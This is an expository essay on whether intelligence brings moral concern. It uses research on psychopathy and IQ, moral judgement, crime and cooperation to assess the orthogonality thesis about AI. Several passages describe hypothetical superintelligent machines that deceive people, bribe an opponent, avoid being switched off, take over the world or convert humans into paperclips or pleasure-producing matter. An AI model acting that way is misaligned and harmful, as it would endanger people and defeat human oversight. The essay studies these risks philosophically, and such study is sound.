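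Michels examined 143 studies of the "dark triad", which consists of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people). The average correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was -0.075, based on 34,253 people. For the other two traits it was about 0.02, which could easily be chance, and was based on far fewer people. Michels also found a small negative link for Factor 2, but none for the interpersonal facet. The two meta-analyses drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but it does show that the result holds under a different researcher's rules about which studies to include.

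One of Michels's findings doesn't fit. Seven research teams supplied raw data on 966 people, whose average IQ was 93. Most of the data sets had correlations of around -0.1 on their own, but the correlation was -0.32 when Michels combined them. Each sample may have covered too narrow a range of scores. In a prison where nearly everyone scores between 20 and 30 on the checklist, a trend that runs from 0 to 40 is hard to see. But combining samples can also create a trend. If one institution held people with low IQs and high psychopathy scores, and another held the reverse, the difference between the institutions would look like a link between the traits. Michels suspects that the analysis of more than a hundred results is more credible than the one based on seven.

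An average correlation near zero could hide a curved relationship, such as a cluster of very intelligent people among the most psychopathic. In the raw data, a straight line accounted for 10.4% of the variation in IQ and a curve for 11.2%, so the relationship was hardly curved at all.

Corrections of the Lecter myth sometimes overstate how much less intelligent psychopaths are. One, in Mètode, is that psychopathy "tends to imply lower general and emotional intelligence", but a two-point difference in IQ is almost no help in predicting an individual's intelligence.

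### The ones who don't get caught

Most research with the checklist takes place in prisons and secure hospitals. If clever psychopaths are better at avoiding arrest, these studies may underestimate how common they are. Suppose that 1,000 psychopaths commit crimes and that 100 of them are very clever. The police catch 60% of the ordinary ones but only 20% of the clever ones. The prison then holds 540 ordinary psychopaths and 20 clever ones, so a researcher there would find that 3.6% of psychopaths are very clever, when the true figure is 10%.

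Many psychopaths must be outside prison. Even in a country that imprisoned 1% of its adults, and where 35% of prisoners were psychopaths, imprisoned psychopaths would make up 0.35% of adults. If at least 1% of all adults are psychopaths, about two-thirds or more of them would be free.

But studies outside prison haven't found that psychopaths are unusually intelligent. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues describe a 2013 meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues that excluded prisoners, psychiatric patients and children, and found no association between psychopathy and intelligence. We would expect this result if prison samples slightly exaggerate the negative link, but not if psychopaths outside prison were unusually intelligent. However, samples of students and other volunteers contain few people with extreme scores, and they rely on questionnaires that a good liar could answer however he liked.

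Researchers have tried to study "successful" psychopaths directly, but the label is poor. Kiehl (2008), in *A reply to De Oliveira-Souza, Ignácio, and Moll and Schaich Borg*, observes that the distinction rests largely on whether a person has been convicted, rather than on what crimes they have committed. A man whose victims never go to the police counts as successful by that standard, even if he has lost every job he ever had.

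Michels doubts that people with dark traits are "getting ahead" of others, and finds no convincing evidence that they are. If some do succeed, superior intelligence is not the general explanation, because as a group they don't have it. Group averages don't show whether intelligence makes a particular psychopath more successful or more dangerous.

### Reading other people

IQ tests might not measure the kind of intelligence a manipulator needs most. Knowing what people believe and how they feel makes it easier to deceive them. Psychologists call the ability to work this out theory of mind, and they distinguish it from sharing the feelings. One influential hypothesis is that psychopaths read other people fairly well but feel little in response. A con man who recognized that a widow was lonely, but felt no sympathy and saw her loneliness only as useful to him, would fit this hypothesis.

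Song and colleagues tested this with 42 studies of 7,463 people, all using tasks with right and wrong answers. In one task, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind. People with higher psychopathy scores did slightly worse (r = -0.126). The correlation was similar (r = -0.112) when the analysis included only tasks that require a person to represent somebody else's mental state and keep it apart from their own. Interpersonal and affective traits, which include manipulativeness, were associated with marginally worse performance than impulsive and antisocial traits.

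Song and colleagues calculate that the typical study on this subject had only about a 22% chance of detecting an effect this small, and that a study would need nearly 400 participants to have an 80% chance. A small study that finds "no deficit" is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The link with emotional intelligence is stronger. *The relationship between trait psychopathy and emotional intelligence* (Megías, Gómez-Leal and colleagues, 2018) pooled 13 studies of 2,401 people, all using the same test of perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotions. The average correlation with psychopathy was -0.21, or -0.28 without the four studies that used Hare's checklist. Most participants were healthy volunteers with no diagnosis. There were too few studies to separate the four skills, so we don't know whether people with psychopathic traits misread emotions or understand them but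 handle them badly.

Neither meta-analysis can fully separate ability from effort. Somebody who is uninterested in other people's feelings may not try hard on a test about them, and might do better with money at stake. But psychopaths as a group scored slightly below average at reading people, so the results don't support the idea that they make up for average IQs with a special talent for it.

### Knowing the rules

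A person can lack concern for others and still have moral competence, the ability to recognise and predict what people judge right or wrong. Researchers have studied whether psychopaths have this ability, and the best-known early evidence suggested that they did not.

That evidence came from a task first used with children. The task, described in *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014), tests whether people think an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting another child is wrong whatever the teacher says. The psychologist James Blair gave the task to a small sample of psychopaths and found that they did not reliably distinguish conventions, such as not talking in class, from moral rules, such as not hitting. He and others attributed this to a lack of empathy, since someone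 unmoved by a victim's pain would see nothing wrong with hitting except that it breaks a rule.

The psychopaths' mistakes were strange, however. They tended to say that everything was wrong, no matter who allowed it, rather than treating hitting as a mere convention. A prisoner who wanted to look reformed might well answer the same way.

Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, repeated the test with 109 imprisoned offenders, using a forced-choice format that left less room for strategic answers. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders performed, but IQ and some facets of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. Because the original finding failed to replicate with a better method, it is now a weak basis for any claim about psychopaths'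 moral knowledge.

Other studies use moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway train that will otherwise kill five people. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, put 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance, for example by flipping a switch, than with their own hands. The psychopaths' answers did not differ significantly from those of the other two groups. The seven psychopaths with IQ scores on record averaged about 82, below the population average of 100.

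The title of that paper claims more than the experiment can support. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference. The participants also answered "Would you do it?", a question about conduct rather than right and wrong. Tassy and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both what they would do and whether it was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice one person to save several, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This result fits the slogan "they know but don't care" better than the result of the earlier study, which made the slogan famous.

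Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to moral dilemmas and at 0.10 with less principled moral reasoning. They see this as "at best modest support" for the belief that psychopaths fail to understand moral principles. Even the 0.16 may overstate any such failure, because the unusual answer was to kill one person to save more, and utilitarian philosophers, who understand moral principles, would call that answer correct.

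Ordinary dilemmas don't show whether a person chooses to push the man because saving five lives matters so much to them or because killing one matters so little. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people, used a newer method that separately measures sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for doing nothing. A 2020 review by Larsen and colleagues had found no consistent, well-replicated evidence that psychopaths have deficits in moral judgement, but a reply quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology objects that the review covered only dilemma studies of the older kind. With the newer method, people with strong psychopathic traits depart substantially from the usual answers, mainly because they give less weight to moral norms.

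A person can know a norm and still give it little weight. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of the newer research, describes an experiment that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathic people differ both in their own standards and in their grasp of other people's. They may also have particular blind spots. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits were more closely related to people's views on frightening others than to their views on injuring them.

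Most people with psychopathic traits know roughly what others condemn, though a little less reliably than average. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who knows this but has no motivation to act on it is really making a moral judgement. The lack of motivation matters more than the small gaps in knowledge for predicting what such a person will do.

### How many clever psychopaths should there be?

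A correlation close to zero means that clever psychopaths are roughly as common as we would expect by chance. If psychopathy and IQ were independent, the top 1% for psychopathy among a million adults would be 10,000 people, and about 2.3% of them, or 230 people, would have an IQ of 130 or more.

A negative correlation lowers the number. The table gives the results if both traits follow a bell curve, using the correlations above.

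| Correlation with IQ | What it describes | People per million in the top 1% for the trait with an IQ of 130 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No link | 230 |
| -0.07 | Average for total psychopathy | 140 |
| -0.16 | Average for callousness and shallow emotion alone | 70 |
| -0.32 | Raw scores from seven samples | 13 |

Weak correlations have a surprisingly large effect at the extremes. A correlation of -0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence would be too small to notice in everyday life, but it would reduce the number of highly intelligent psychopaths by more than a third. A country with 50 million adults would still have about 7,000 of them, and about 650 even if the correlation were -0.32.

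Nobody has counted these people, and real psychopathy scores don't follow a neat bell curve, so the figures are only a guide to scale. We know clever psychopaths exist without relying on the formula, because clinicians have described individual cases ever since Cleckley. The formula implies that we should expect such cases in any large population unless something about high intelligence prevents psychopathy, and the research has found nothing that does.

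### What follows from them

Intelligent psychopaths refute the claim that high intelligence, at least at human levels, always brings concern for others. They can follow an argument about other people's suffering as well as anyone and remain unmoved by it. Even if something is wrong with their emotions, they are a fair test, because the claim is that intelligence is enough on its own. The claim might still hold for an intelligence far beyond any human's, and no human example can settle that.

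The existence of intelligent psychopaths doesn't show that intelligence causes callousness. About 22,750 people in a million have IQs of 130 or more. If 140 of those are in the top 1% for psychopathy, that is 0.6% of the group, compared with 1% of the whole population. Someone with a very high IQ is, if anything, slightly less likely than average to be a psychopath.

Intelligent psychopaths support one part of the orthogonality thesis, that a mind can be capable without caring about others. They don't show that an intelligent mind could have any goal at all, such as calculating the digits of pi. The traits on Hare's checklist include a need for stimulation, a habit of living off other people and promiscuity. These suggest familiar human wants, such as excitement, money and sex, without the usual regard for whoever is in the way. The rest of the thesis therefore has to depend on other arguments.

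Psychopaths are also better evidence about indifference than about malice. Some enjoy hurting people, but psychologists treat sadism as a separate trait. Michels notes that researchers have recently added it to the dark triad to make a "dark tetrad", which would add nothing if a high psychopathy score already implied sadism.

The last difficulty is that many psychopaths plan their own lives badly. Lack of long-term goals, impulsivity and irresponsibility are three of the five items in the checklist's lifestyle facet, and anyone who scores zero on all five can reach 30 only by scoring the maximum on every other item. Mètode points out that this conflicts with the popular image, because premeditated violence takes foresight and disregard for consequences is a feature of the condition. Not every psychopath has every feature, so a careful one is possible but not typical.

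It is hard to say whether bad planning of this kind shows a lack of skill. A psychopath may ruin his next year because he doesn't care about it, like Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. In that case he could be excellent at getting what he wants, but want only short-term things. Or he may care about next year and be unable to stop himself. An IQ test can't distinguish these cases, and in both his life is a poor guide to what a cold, far-sighted planner would do, whether human or machine. A patient embezzler would be a better guide, but if he is never impulsive and has committed no other crimes, he won't score high enough on Hare's checklist to count as a psychopath.

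## Would a sufficiently intelligent agent recognise morality and act on it?

A clever psychopath can know what other people condemn and remain unmoved. Someone who thinks intelligence brings goodness can reply that no human is clever enough, and that a far more intelligent agent would see why cruelty is wrong and stop wanting it. The strongest version of this reply has three premises:

1. There are moral facts, which hold whatever anybody thinks or wants.
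2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Anyone who judges that an act is wrong is thereby motivated not to do it.

If all three are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent would have some motivation to act morally, even if its makers wanted it to care only about paperclips.

The first premise is moral realism. The third is a strong form of motivational internalism, the view that moral judgement motivates by itself. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) calls the combined premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that they are all true, but thinks they could be.

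The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) defends something close to the whole argument in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. He puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and, after weighing the objections, gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds. Most philosophers who accept one of the premises are not thinking about AI. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The survey didn't cover the second premise, but Dung says that few philosophers now defend moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral facts. Immanuel Kant held early versions of the second and third premises. In Müller and Cannon's account, he thought that more rational beings see more clearly what is right and are more strongly motivated to do it.

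Fewer philosophers accept both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both survey questions, between 6% and 41% of them favour both views. The figure would be 27% if the two views were independent (0.65 × 0.41), but it is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

### Finding the moral facts

The argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally needs moral facts that don't depend on the agent's goals. Häggström illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to win at Go. Suppose we tell it that killing everyone has "negative utility". If utility means games won, the statement is false, and greater intelligence would make the machine better at rejecting it. If the statement means that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, the machine can accept it without changing its plans.

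Philosophers have not settled whether any such standard exists, but rejecting moral realism has less serious consequences than people often suppose. Müller and Cannon consider defending the case for AI risk by assuming that all goals are equally good, but they think this would leave people unable even to discuss whether human extinction is bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he doubts realism himself and still argues about ethics almost daily. He also cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects the usual form of realism but is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong.

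To support the second premise, Bentham's Bulldog compares morality to mathematics. A machine capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and if it can discover abstract truths about numbers, it should be able to discover abstract truths about right and wrong.

Moral mistakes can be harder to detect than mathematical ones, which tend to lead to contradictions or collapsed bridges. A man who cares only about his own village can be consistent and still build good bridges. A commenter on the post compares the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a fully consistent set. Reasoning takes a thinker to a nearby centre, which may not be the true one. Bentham's Bulldog answers that reasoning also lets people grasp new truths. It sometimes does, but he would still have to explain why a mind that started with very different values would grasp the same moral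 truths as we do.

Bostrom says that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, a superb planner might lack the faculty for comprehending them. Similarly, a chemist with no sense of smell could run a successful perfume business by identifying every compound with instruments and predicting which scents would sell, without knowing what a rose smells like. A machine might predict moral verdicts just as well without the comprehension that is supposed to motivate moral action.

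Bostrom's reply works only if moral comprehension requires something that planning doesn't. If it requires the capacity to suffer, for example, a machine might lack it, depending on the machine's design. If it requires only careful general reasoning, a superb planner would probably already have it. Bostrom doesn't try to settle which is right, because he needs only the possibility of a planner without moral comprehension, which anyone who wants to rely on a machine's conscience has to rule out.

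### Psychopaths as a test of internalism

Externalists, who reject the third premise, think a person can judge an act wrong without caring that it is wrong. Their standard counterexample is the amoralist, who understands morality very well, gives other people good moral advice and may write excellent ethics papers, but feels no motivation to do what is right. Psychopaths may be real amoralists.

Strong internalists reply that such people aren't really making moral judgements. Dung describes two versions of this reply. In the first, from the philosopher R. M. Hare (not Robert Hare of the psychopathy checklist), amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. A psychopath who calls theft "wrong" means only that people call it wrong, much as an atheist might call a food "unclean" when explaining a religion's rules. In the second, amoralists don't fully understand what moral words mean.

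Experiments on psychopaths can't easily decide between internalists and externalists. People with psychopathic traits know, with small gaps, what others condemn. An externalist can take this as evidence of moral judgement without motivation, while an internalist can take it as evidence that psychopaths are good at reporting other people's judgements. To settle this, researchers would need a test of sincere moral judgement that didn't depend on whether the person was motivated. Strong internalists would reject any such test, because they think motivation is part of what makes a moral judgement sincere.

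The argument about AI has a problem whichever side is right. If psychopaths do make moral judgements, the third premise is false. If they only repeat the words, the third premise could still be true, but a person can evidently be intelligent and fluent in moral talk without making moral judgements. That undermines the second premise, because "discovering" the moral facts now has to include caring about them, and nobody has shown that an intelligent agent must care.

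Dung similarly says that internalism is a claim about when we can describe someone as making a moral judgement. It doesn't predict what will cause a machine to behave well. Suppose a superintelligent machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist can accept that this might happen and merely add that the machine wasn't sincere, which Dung says is "not comforting".

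Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. This explains psychopaths more naturally, but a machine might not be psychologically normal, and it might be rational only in the sense of planning well. Many internalists also accept that other motives can outweigh the moral one, as seems to happen when people believe they should give more to charity but don't. The three premises therefore need a fourth, that the moral motive would outweigh the others.

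### Müller and Cannon's two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon challenge the case for AI risk without openly relying on the three premises. They reconstruct the standard case as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different sense in each. In the first, it has its general sense, which includes thinking about ethics. In the second, it has the narrower sense of skill at finding means to ends. The argument is then invalid because the word changes meaning, as "banks" does in "Banks lend money and rivers have banks, so rivers have something that lends money."

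An obvious repair is to use the narrow sense of "intelligence" throughout, since a good enough planner could be dangerous without any interest in ethics. Müller and Cannon reply that a program can be unbeatable at Go without knowing that anything exists outside the board, and that it would have to consider the wider world to threaten anyone. They say people worried about AI think a greatly improved Go program might realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But these people don't expect it to realise that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, since an adult playing chess with a child can realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

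Häggström answers that the machine could consider every thought on the list. It would act on the thought about bribery because bribery helps it win, but would have no such reason to act on the thought about honour. He therefore thinks skill at achieving goals is the only kind of intelligence either premise requires. Dung agrees that a superintelligent system could probably reconsider its goals, but thinks it might have no motive to change them, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses the murder pill.

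Even a pure planner would sometimes change its final goal. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that wants to protect ecosystems and can read the paperclip-maker's code. It offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip-maker adopts its goal. If the paperclip-maker refuses, the stronger machine will destroy it and any paperclips it finds. Accepting would result in more paperclips, so the paperclip-maker accepts. Bostrom describes an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal, and lets others verify this, so that they will trust it in deals. Both agents change their goals to serve the ones they already had, not because they have discovered that the new goals are better.

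The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip-maker couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that did this had never had paperclips as its final goal, and that its goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this defence has a weakness, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal of the kind he describes, which is part of what his opponents deny.

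Müller and Cannon's argument also has a gap. People do revise their goals, but this doesn't show that every general intelligence would. Dung suggests that the human counterpart of a machine's final goal may be a basic drive, such as hunger or the need for oxygen. People can't reason their way out of these drives. A hunger striker, for example, can refuse food but can't decide to stop being hungry.

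Müller and Cannon show that a planner with a broad enough view to be dangerous should also be able to think about ethics. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a dangerous machine would be too stupid to understand what was wrong with its plans, but they don't show that understanding this would stop it.

### Railton on learning ethics and everything else together

*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) suggests that the way minds learn may link intelligence and ethics. An infant learns by forming expectations and correcting them. Because the people around her are what she most needs to predict, she gradually learns to represent their goals and beliefs, including those that differ from her own. She also has to trust her senses and other people before she has evidence that they are reliable, because otherwise she could never collect any.

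Moral behaviour appears early in the same process. By their second year, children will help a stranger finish a task without being offered a reward. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist instructions from adults in authority if they think the instructions are unfair or unduly harmful. Railton proposes a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If he is right, removing a highly intelligent system's ethical sensitivity might seriously damage the rest of its intelligence.

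Railton offers psychopaths as suggestive evidence, because they have problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. This is some support for a connection, but the average link between psychopathy and IQ is tiny, so the damage to general intelligence can't usually be severe. He also admits that Machiavellian people can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others, but replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one. Self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn to handle more situations than cars that each kept theirs for competitive advantage.

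Dung notes that Railton doesn't claim superintelligent systems must be moral, and appears to claim only that they would tend to become moral by default. That claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but if true it would make AI much less frightening. Dung gives Railton the same answer he gives Müller and Cannon, which is that being good at moral reasoning is an ability, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals. To refute the thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn particular abilities.

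This answer works better against Müller and Cannon than against Railton. Railton uses "ethical sensitivity" to mean a capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. He also thinks that human learning depends on curiosity and a default willingness to cooperate, which are motives as well as abilities. If no machine could become highly intelligent without such motives, he would have met Dung's challenge.

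But machines may not need cooperative motives to learn. Railton himself points to language systems that learn grammar and meaning by predicting large bodies of text. Cooperative people had to write that text, but a system can learn from it without being cooperative. A cooperative motive might also disappear once it stopped being useful. Railton says that superintelligent machines should be able to see that people are "more valuable as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder", but this would protect us only for as long as it was true.

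Replying to Railton's optimism about moral intuition, Greene (2017) argues that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided intuitions. He distinguishes learning that builds a model of what actions lead to from learning that reinforces whatever has worked before. A person who learned the second way might still feel that an act was wrong, or harmless, after circumstances had changed. A machine's ethics could therefore be closely tied to its intelligence and still be bad.

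### Aaronson on education

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, objects that the practical version of the orthogonality thesis conflicts with many people's belief that education improves people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. If intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, education should improve only the ability. Aaronson thinks it has improved both, and credits it with widening people's sympathies and helping to end slavery.

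He calls his own view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". A superintelligent paperclip-maker could exist, just as there are people with IQs of 180 who care mostly about heroin. But he thinks intelligence and goals don't usually diverge that much unless something has forced them to. It would be strange for a machine to master moral philosophy in order to deceive people without ever using it to question its own goal.

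Joshua Zelinsky, a commenter, replied that education may improve people because of how human brains work. Much of the improvement may not require a change in final goals. A man who loves his dog will stop feeding it chocolate once he learns that chocolate is poisonous to dogs, but the same fact would help a man who wanted to kill the dog. If most pupils already care about other people to some extent, teaching them will do good on the whole, so a defender of the orthogonality thesis can support schools without contradiction.

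Yudkowsky also replied in the comments that all of Aaronson's evidence comes from humans, who share most of their emotions and much of their culture. He allows that a paperclip-maker might reflect on itself, but he thinks reflection has many possible stopping points, and that a mind that started with alien goals would settle on one that was no friendlier to us. Häggström describes the same disagreement as one about how many goals a self-revising mind could end up with. It could end up with almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only one if the Tall Order is true. The number could also be somewhere in between, in which case developers would need to start a machine close enough to a good goal.

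Aaronson accepted that paperclip-makers are possible and said he was talking about the minds people are likely to build. He expects these minds to learn about the world and how to behave in the same process, as GPT-style models do. He also conceded that people who accept the orthogonality thesis could value knowledge for its own sake, though they would have to ask about a pupil's goals before calling education useful. He already does this in extreme cases, saying the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan had never learned how to build nuclear weapons.

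Aaronson's historical evidence is less convincing. He describes the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted better scientists. Other commenters objected that Fritz Haber, a brilliant chemist, had developed chemical weapons for Germany in the previous war, and that the Soviet army, which did much of the fighting against the Nazis, served another totalitarian state. Many of the scientists on Aaronson's list were Jewish, so the Nazis would have driven them away regardless of how intelligence affects morals.

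In the same discussion, Aaronson more usefully distinguishes kindliness from the ability to make justified moral decisions in unfamiliar situations. In his experience, only the second correlates with intelligence and education. If he is right, intelligence mostly helps people who already care about others work out what to do, which fits the orthogonality thesis rather well.

### Pearce on feeling other people's pain

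In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce argues that a mind that doesn't care about others is missing some knowledge. He describes a full-spectrum superintelligence as one that understands what experiences are like from the inside as well as how minds work. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel touches that they see others receive. Such a superintelligence would have a much more powerful version of this ability, and Pearce thinks it couldn't wantonly hurt anyone because it would feel their pain as its own.

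He accepts that some sociopaths have high IQs and know that their victims suffer. He replies that IQ tests do not measure the ability to represent another person's point of view, and that failing to represent it is an intellectual failure as well as a moral one. Ordinary people share the failure to a lesser degree.

Much of this changes the definition of intelligence without changing what machines can do. Pearce himself accepts that a powerful machine with no feelings could convert the world's matter into whatever its program specifies. A reply on the page that defends his view even says such a machine could "take over the world". It would lack full-spectrum intelligence, but it could still harm people.

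Pearce's one important factual claim is that a mind that fully represented someone's pain would be moved to relieve it. A commenter, G Gordon Worley III, objects that people feel for others because they use the same mental machinery to model themselves and other people, and that a superintelligent machine might work differently. Even a machine that did feel our pain could end its own discomfort without helping us, just as a visitor who can't bear to watch a patient suffer may leave the room instead of fetching a nurse. To be reliably kind, the machine would have to care about our pain and not just its own discomfort.

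### Whether a moral machine would spare us

The three premises could all be true, and Häggström thinks anyone unsure about them should lower their estimate of the risk from AI somewhat, though not to zero. How much lower depends on what the moral facts are. Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want humans to remain as they are, and suggests that it might rebuild us as something happier.

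Häggström recalls a harsher possibility from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says that we should maximise pleasure minus pain. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently. A machine that discovered this morality and had to act on it would convert all the matter it could, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the rest of the accessible universe. But people could impose that compromise only on a machine that did not have to act on the true morality.

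## Are more intelligent people less harmful to others?

Researchers can't observe an ideal reasoner, but they can check whether people who score higher on intelligence tests do less harm. Crime is the easiest harm to count because courts record it. *Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia article, reports that offenders score 8 to 10 IQ points lower than other people on average, and that IQ correlates with criminal behaviour at about -0.20. This correlation is too weak to predict whether a particular person will break the law, but the differences across a whole population are large.

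### Convictions in Finland and Sweden

Some of the best evidence comes from Nordic countries, where young men take an intelligence test before or during military service. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) studied 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987. The army had tested their verbal, mathematical and spatial reasoning and scored them on a nine-point scale. The study measured offending between ages 15 and 21 with nine indicators from official records. Men in the bottom three bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by 21 as men in the top three. The other indicators showed differences of similar size, and verbal ability was no more strongly linked to offending than the other abilities.

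The psychologist Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, reads the study's graphs as showing about ten times as much violent crime in the bottom fifth of the ability range as in the top fifth. The trend is nearly straight but bends slightly at both ends. Men in the second-lowest group offended most, perhaps because some of the least able live under a carer's supervision. At the top, offending levels off or rises slightly, but Thompson considers this rise minor and far smaller than popular fiction about criminal masterminds would suggest.

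The study can't show what happens among the exceptionally intelligent, because its top band includes everyone with an IQ above about 126, if the bands have the usual spacing. A reader of Thompson's article also pointed out that the sample leaves out men who were exempted from service or dropped out in the first two weeks, so it probably underrepresents the least able.

In a larger and longer Swedish study, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) linked the test scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 to convictions for violent crime up to 2009, when the youngest were in their thirties. The conviction rate fell as ability rose, up to and including the top band, so if the rise at the top in Finland is real, it may not involve violence. Among the brothers in the study, men with a violent conviction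 scored about 10 IQ points lower on average than men without one.

### Comparing brothers

A bad childhood might both lower a boy's test scores and make him violent. Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, growing up with a single mother and town size, but the adjustment made almost no difference. These are crude measures of a childhood, so they also compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing.

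The link between IQ and violent convictions was about half as strong between full brothers as between unrelated men. On average, full brothers in the study had a 6.6% chance of a violent conviction. For a man with that chance, a rough conversion of the results implies that an unrelated man who scored 15 IQ points higher would have about a 3.0% chance, while a brother who scored 15 points higher would have about a 4.4% chance.

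Part of this weakening comes from errors in the test. Brothers tend to have similar abilities, so luck accounts for a larger share of the difference between their scores than between two strangers' scores. Frisell and colleagues calculate that the test would have to be implausibly unreliable to explain all of the weakening. They conclude that something brothers share, possibly the way their parents raised them, explains part of the link, but that most of the link remains after accounting for it.

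Other apparent causes of crime do worse in sibling comparisons. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders* studied more than 650,000 people in Finland and found that each extra $15,000 of family income at age 15 was associated with a 23% lower risk of arrest for a violent crime. The association disappeared in comparisons between siblings who grew up with different family incomes.

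However, comparing brothers doesn't prove that low intelligence causes violence, because brothers may differ about as much in some other trait that explains the link. Frisell and colleagues name impulsivity as a candidate. If impulsive men do worse on intelligence tests and get into more fights, the studies would find a link even if intelligence had no effect on violence.

### Smarter players cooperate more

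Experiments in which people play games for money can reveal more about motives than court records, which show only what people did. Researchers can change the incentives in these games and see who responds.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos ran such experiments with 792 participants, nearly all university students (*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, 2016). For the sessions on intelligence, participants took a test of abstract reasoning and returned two days later to play in groups of either higher or lower scorers. The researchers did not tell participants how the groups were formed.

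The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They each earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round, the same two people had a 75% chance of playing another. Otherwise, they moved on to new partners.

A player who defects on a cooperative partner gains 2 points. If the partner responds by defecting from then on, the player earns 25 points instead of 48 in every later round, a loss of 23. A pair plays three more rounds on average, so the player loses about 69 points in those rounds.

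The two groups cooperated at similar rates in the first few games. The higher scorers then learned to cooperate 80–90% of the time, while the lower scorers stayed at about 40%, partly because they more often broke off successful cooperation to take the extra 2 points. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. These lapses were uncommon, but each one provoked retaliation, and the effects built up. In a different game, where defecting offered no quick gain, the two groups cooperated equally.

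The higher scorers don't seem to have been kinder. They didn't cooperate more at the start, before they had learned which choices earned them more, as kinder people probably would have. When asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. The higher scorers were also at least as quick to punish a partner who defected.

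Higher scorers also cooperated less when cooperating was riskier. In another version of the game, the chance of a further round was only 50%, and cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session of higher scorers. Cooperating was riskier in this version because more players had to do it for it to earn more than defecting. Suppose some players always defect, while others start by cooperating and defect only in response to defection. With a 75% chance of another round, the second strategy earns more if at least 16% of players use it, but with a 50% chance, at least 38% must use it.

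People who scored high on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but most of this lead disappeared with experience. This is roughly what we would expect if agreeable people want to be nice, while intelligent people learn that cooperating benefits them.

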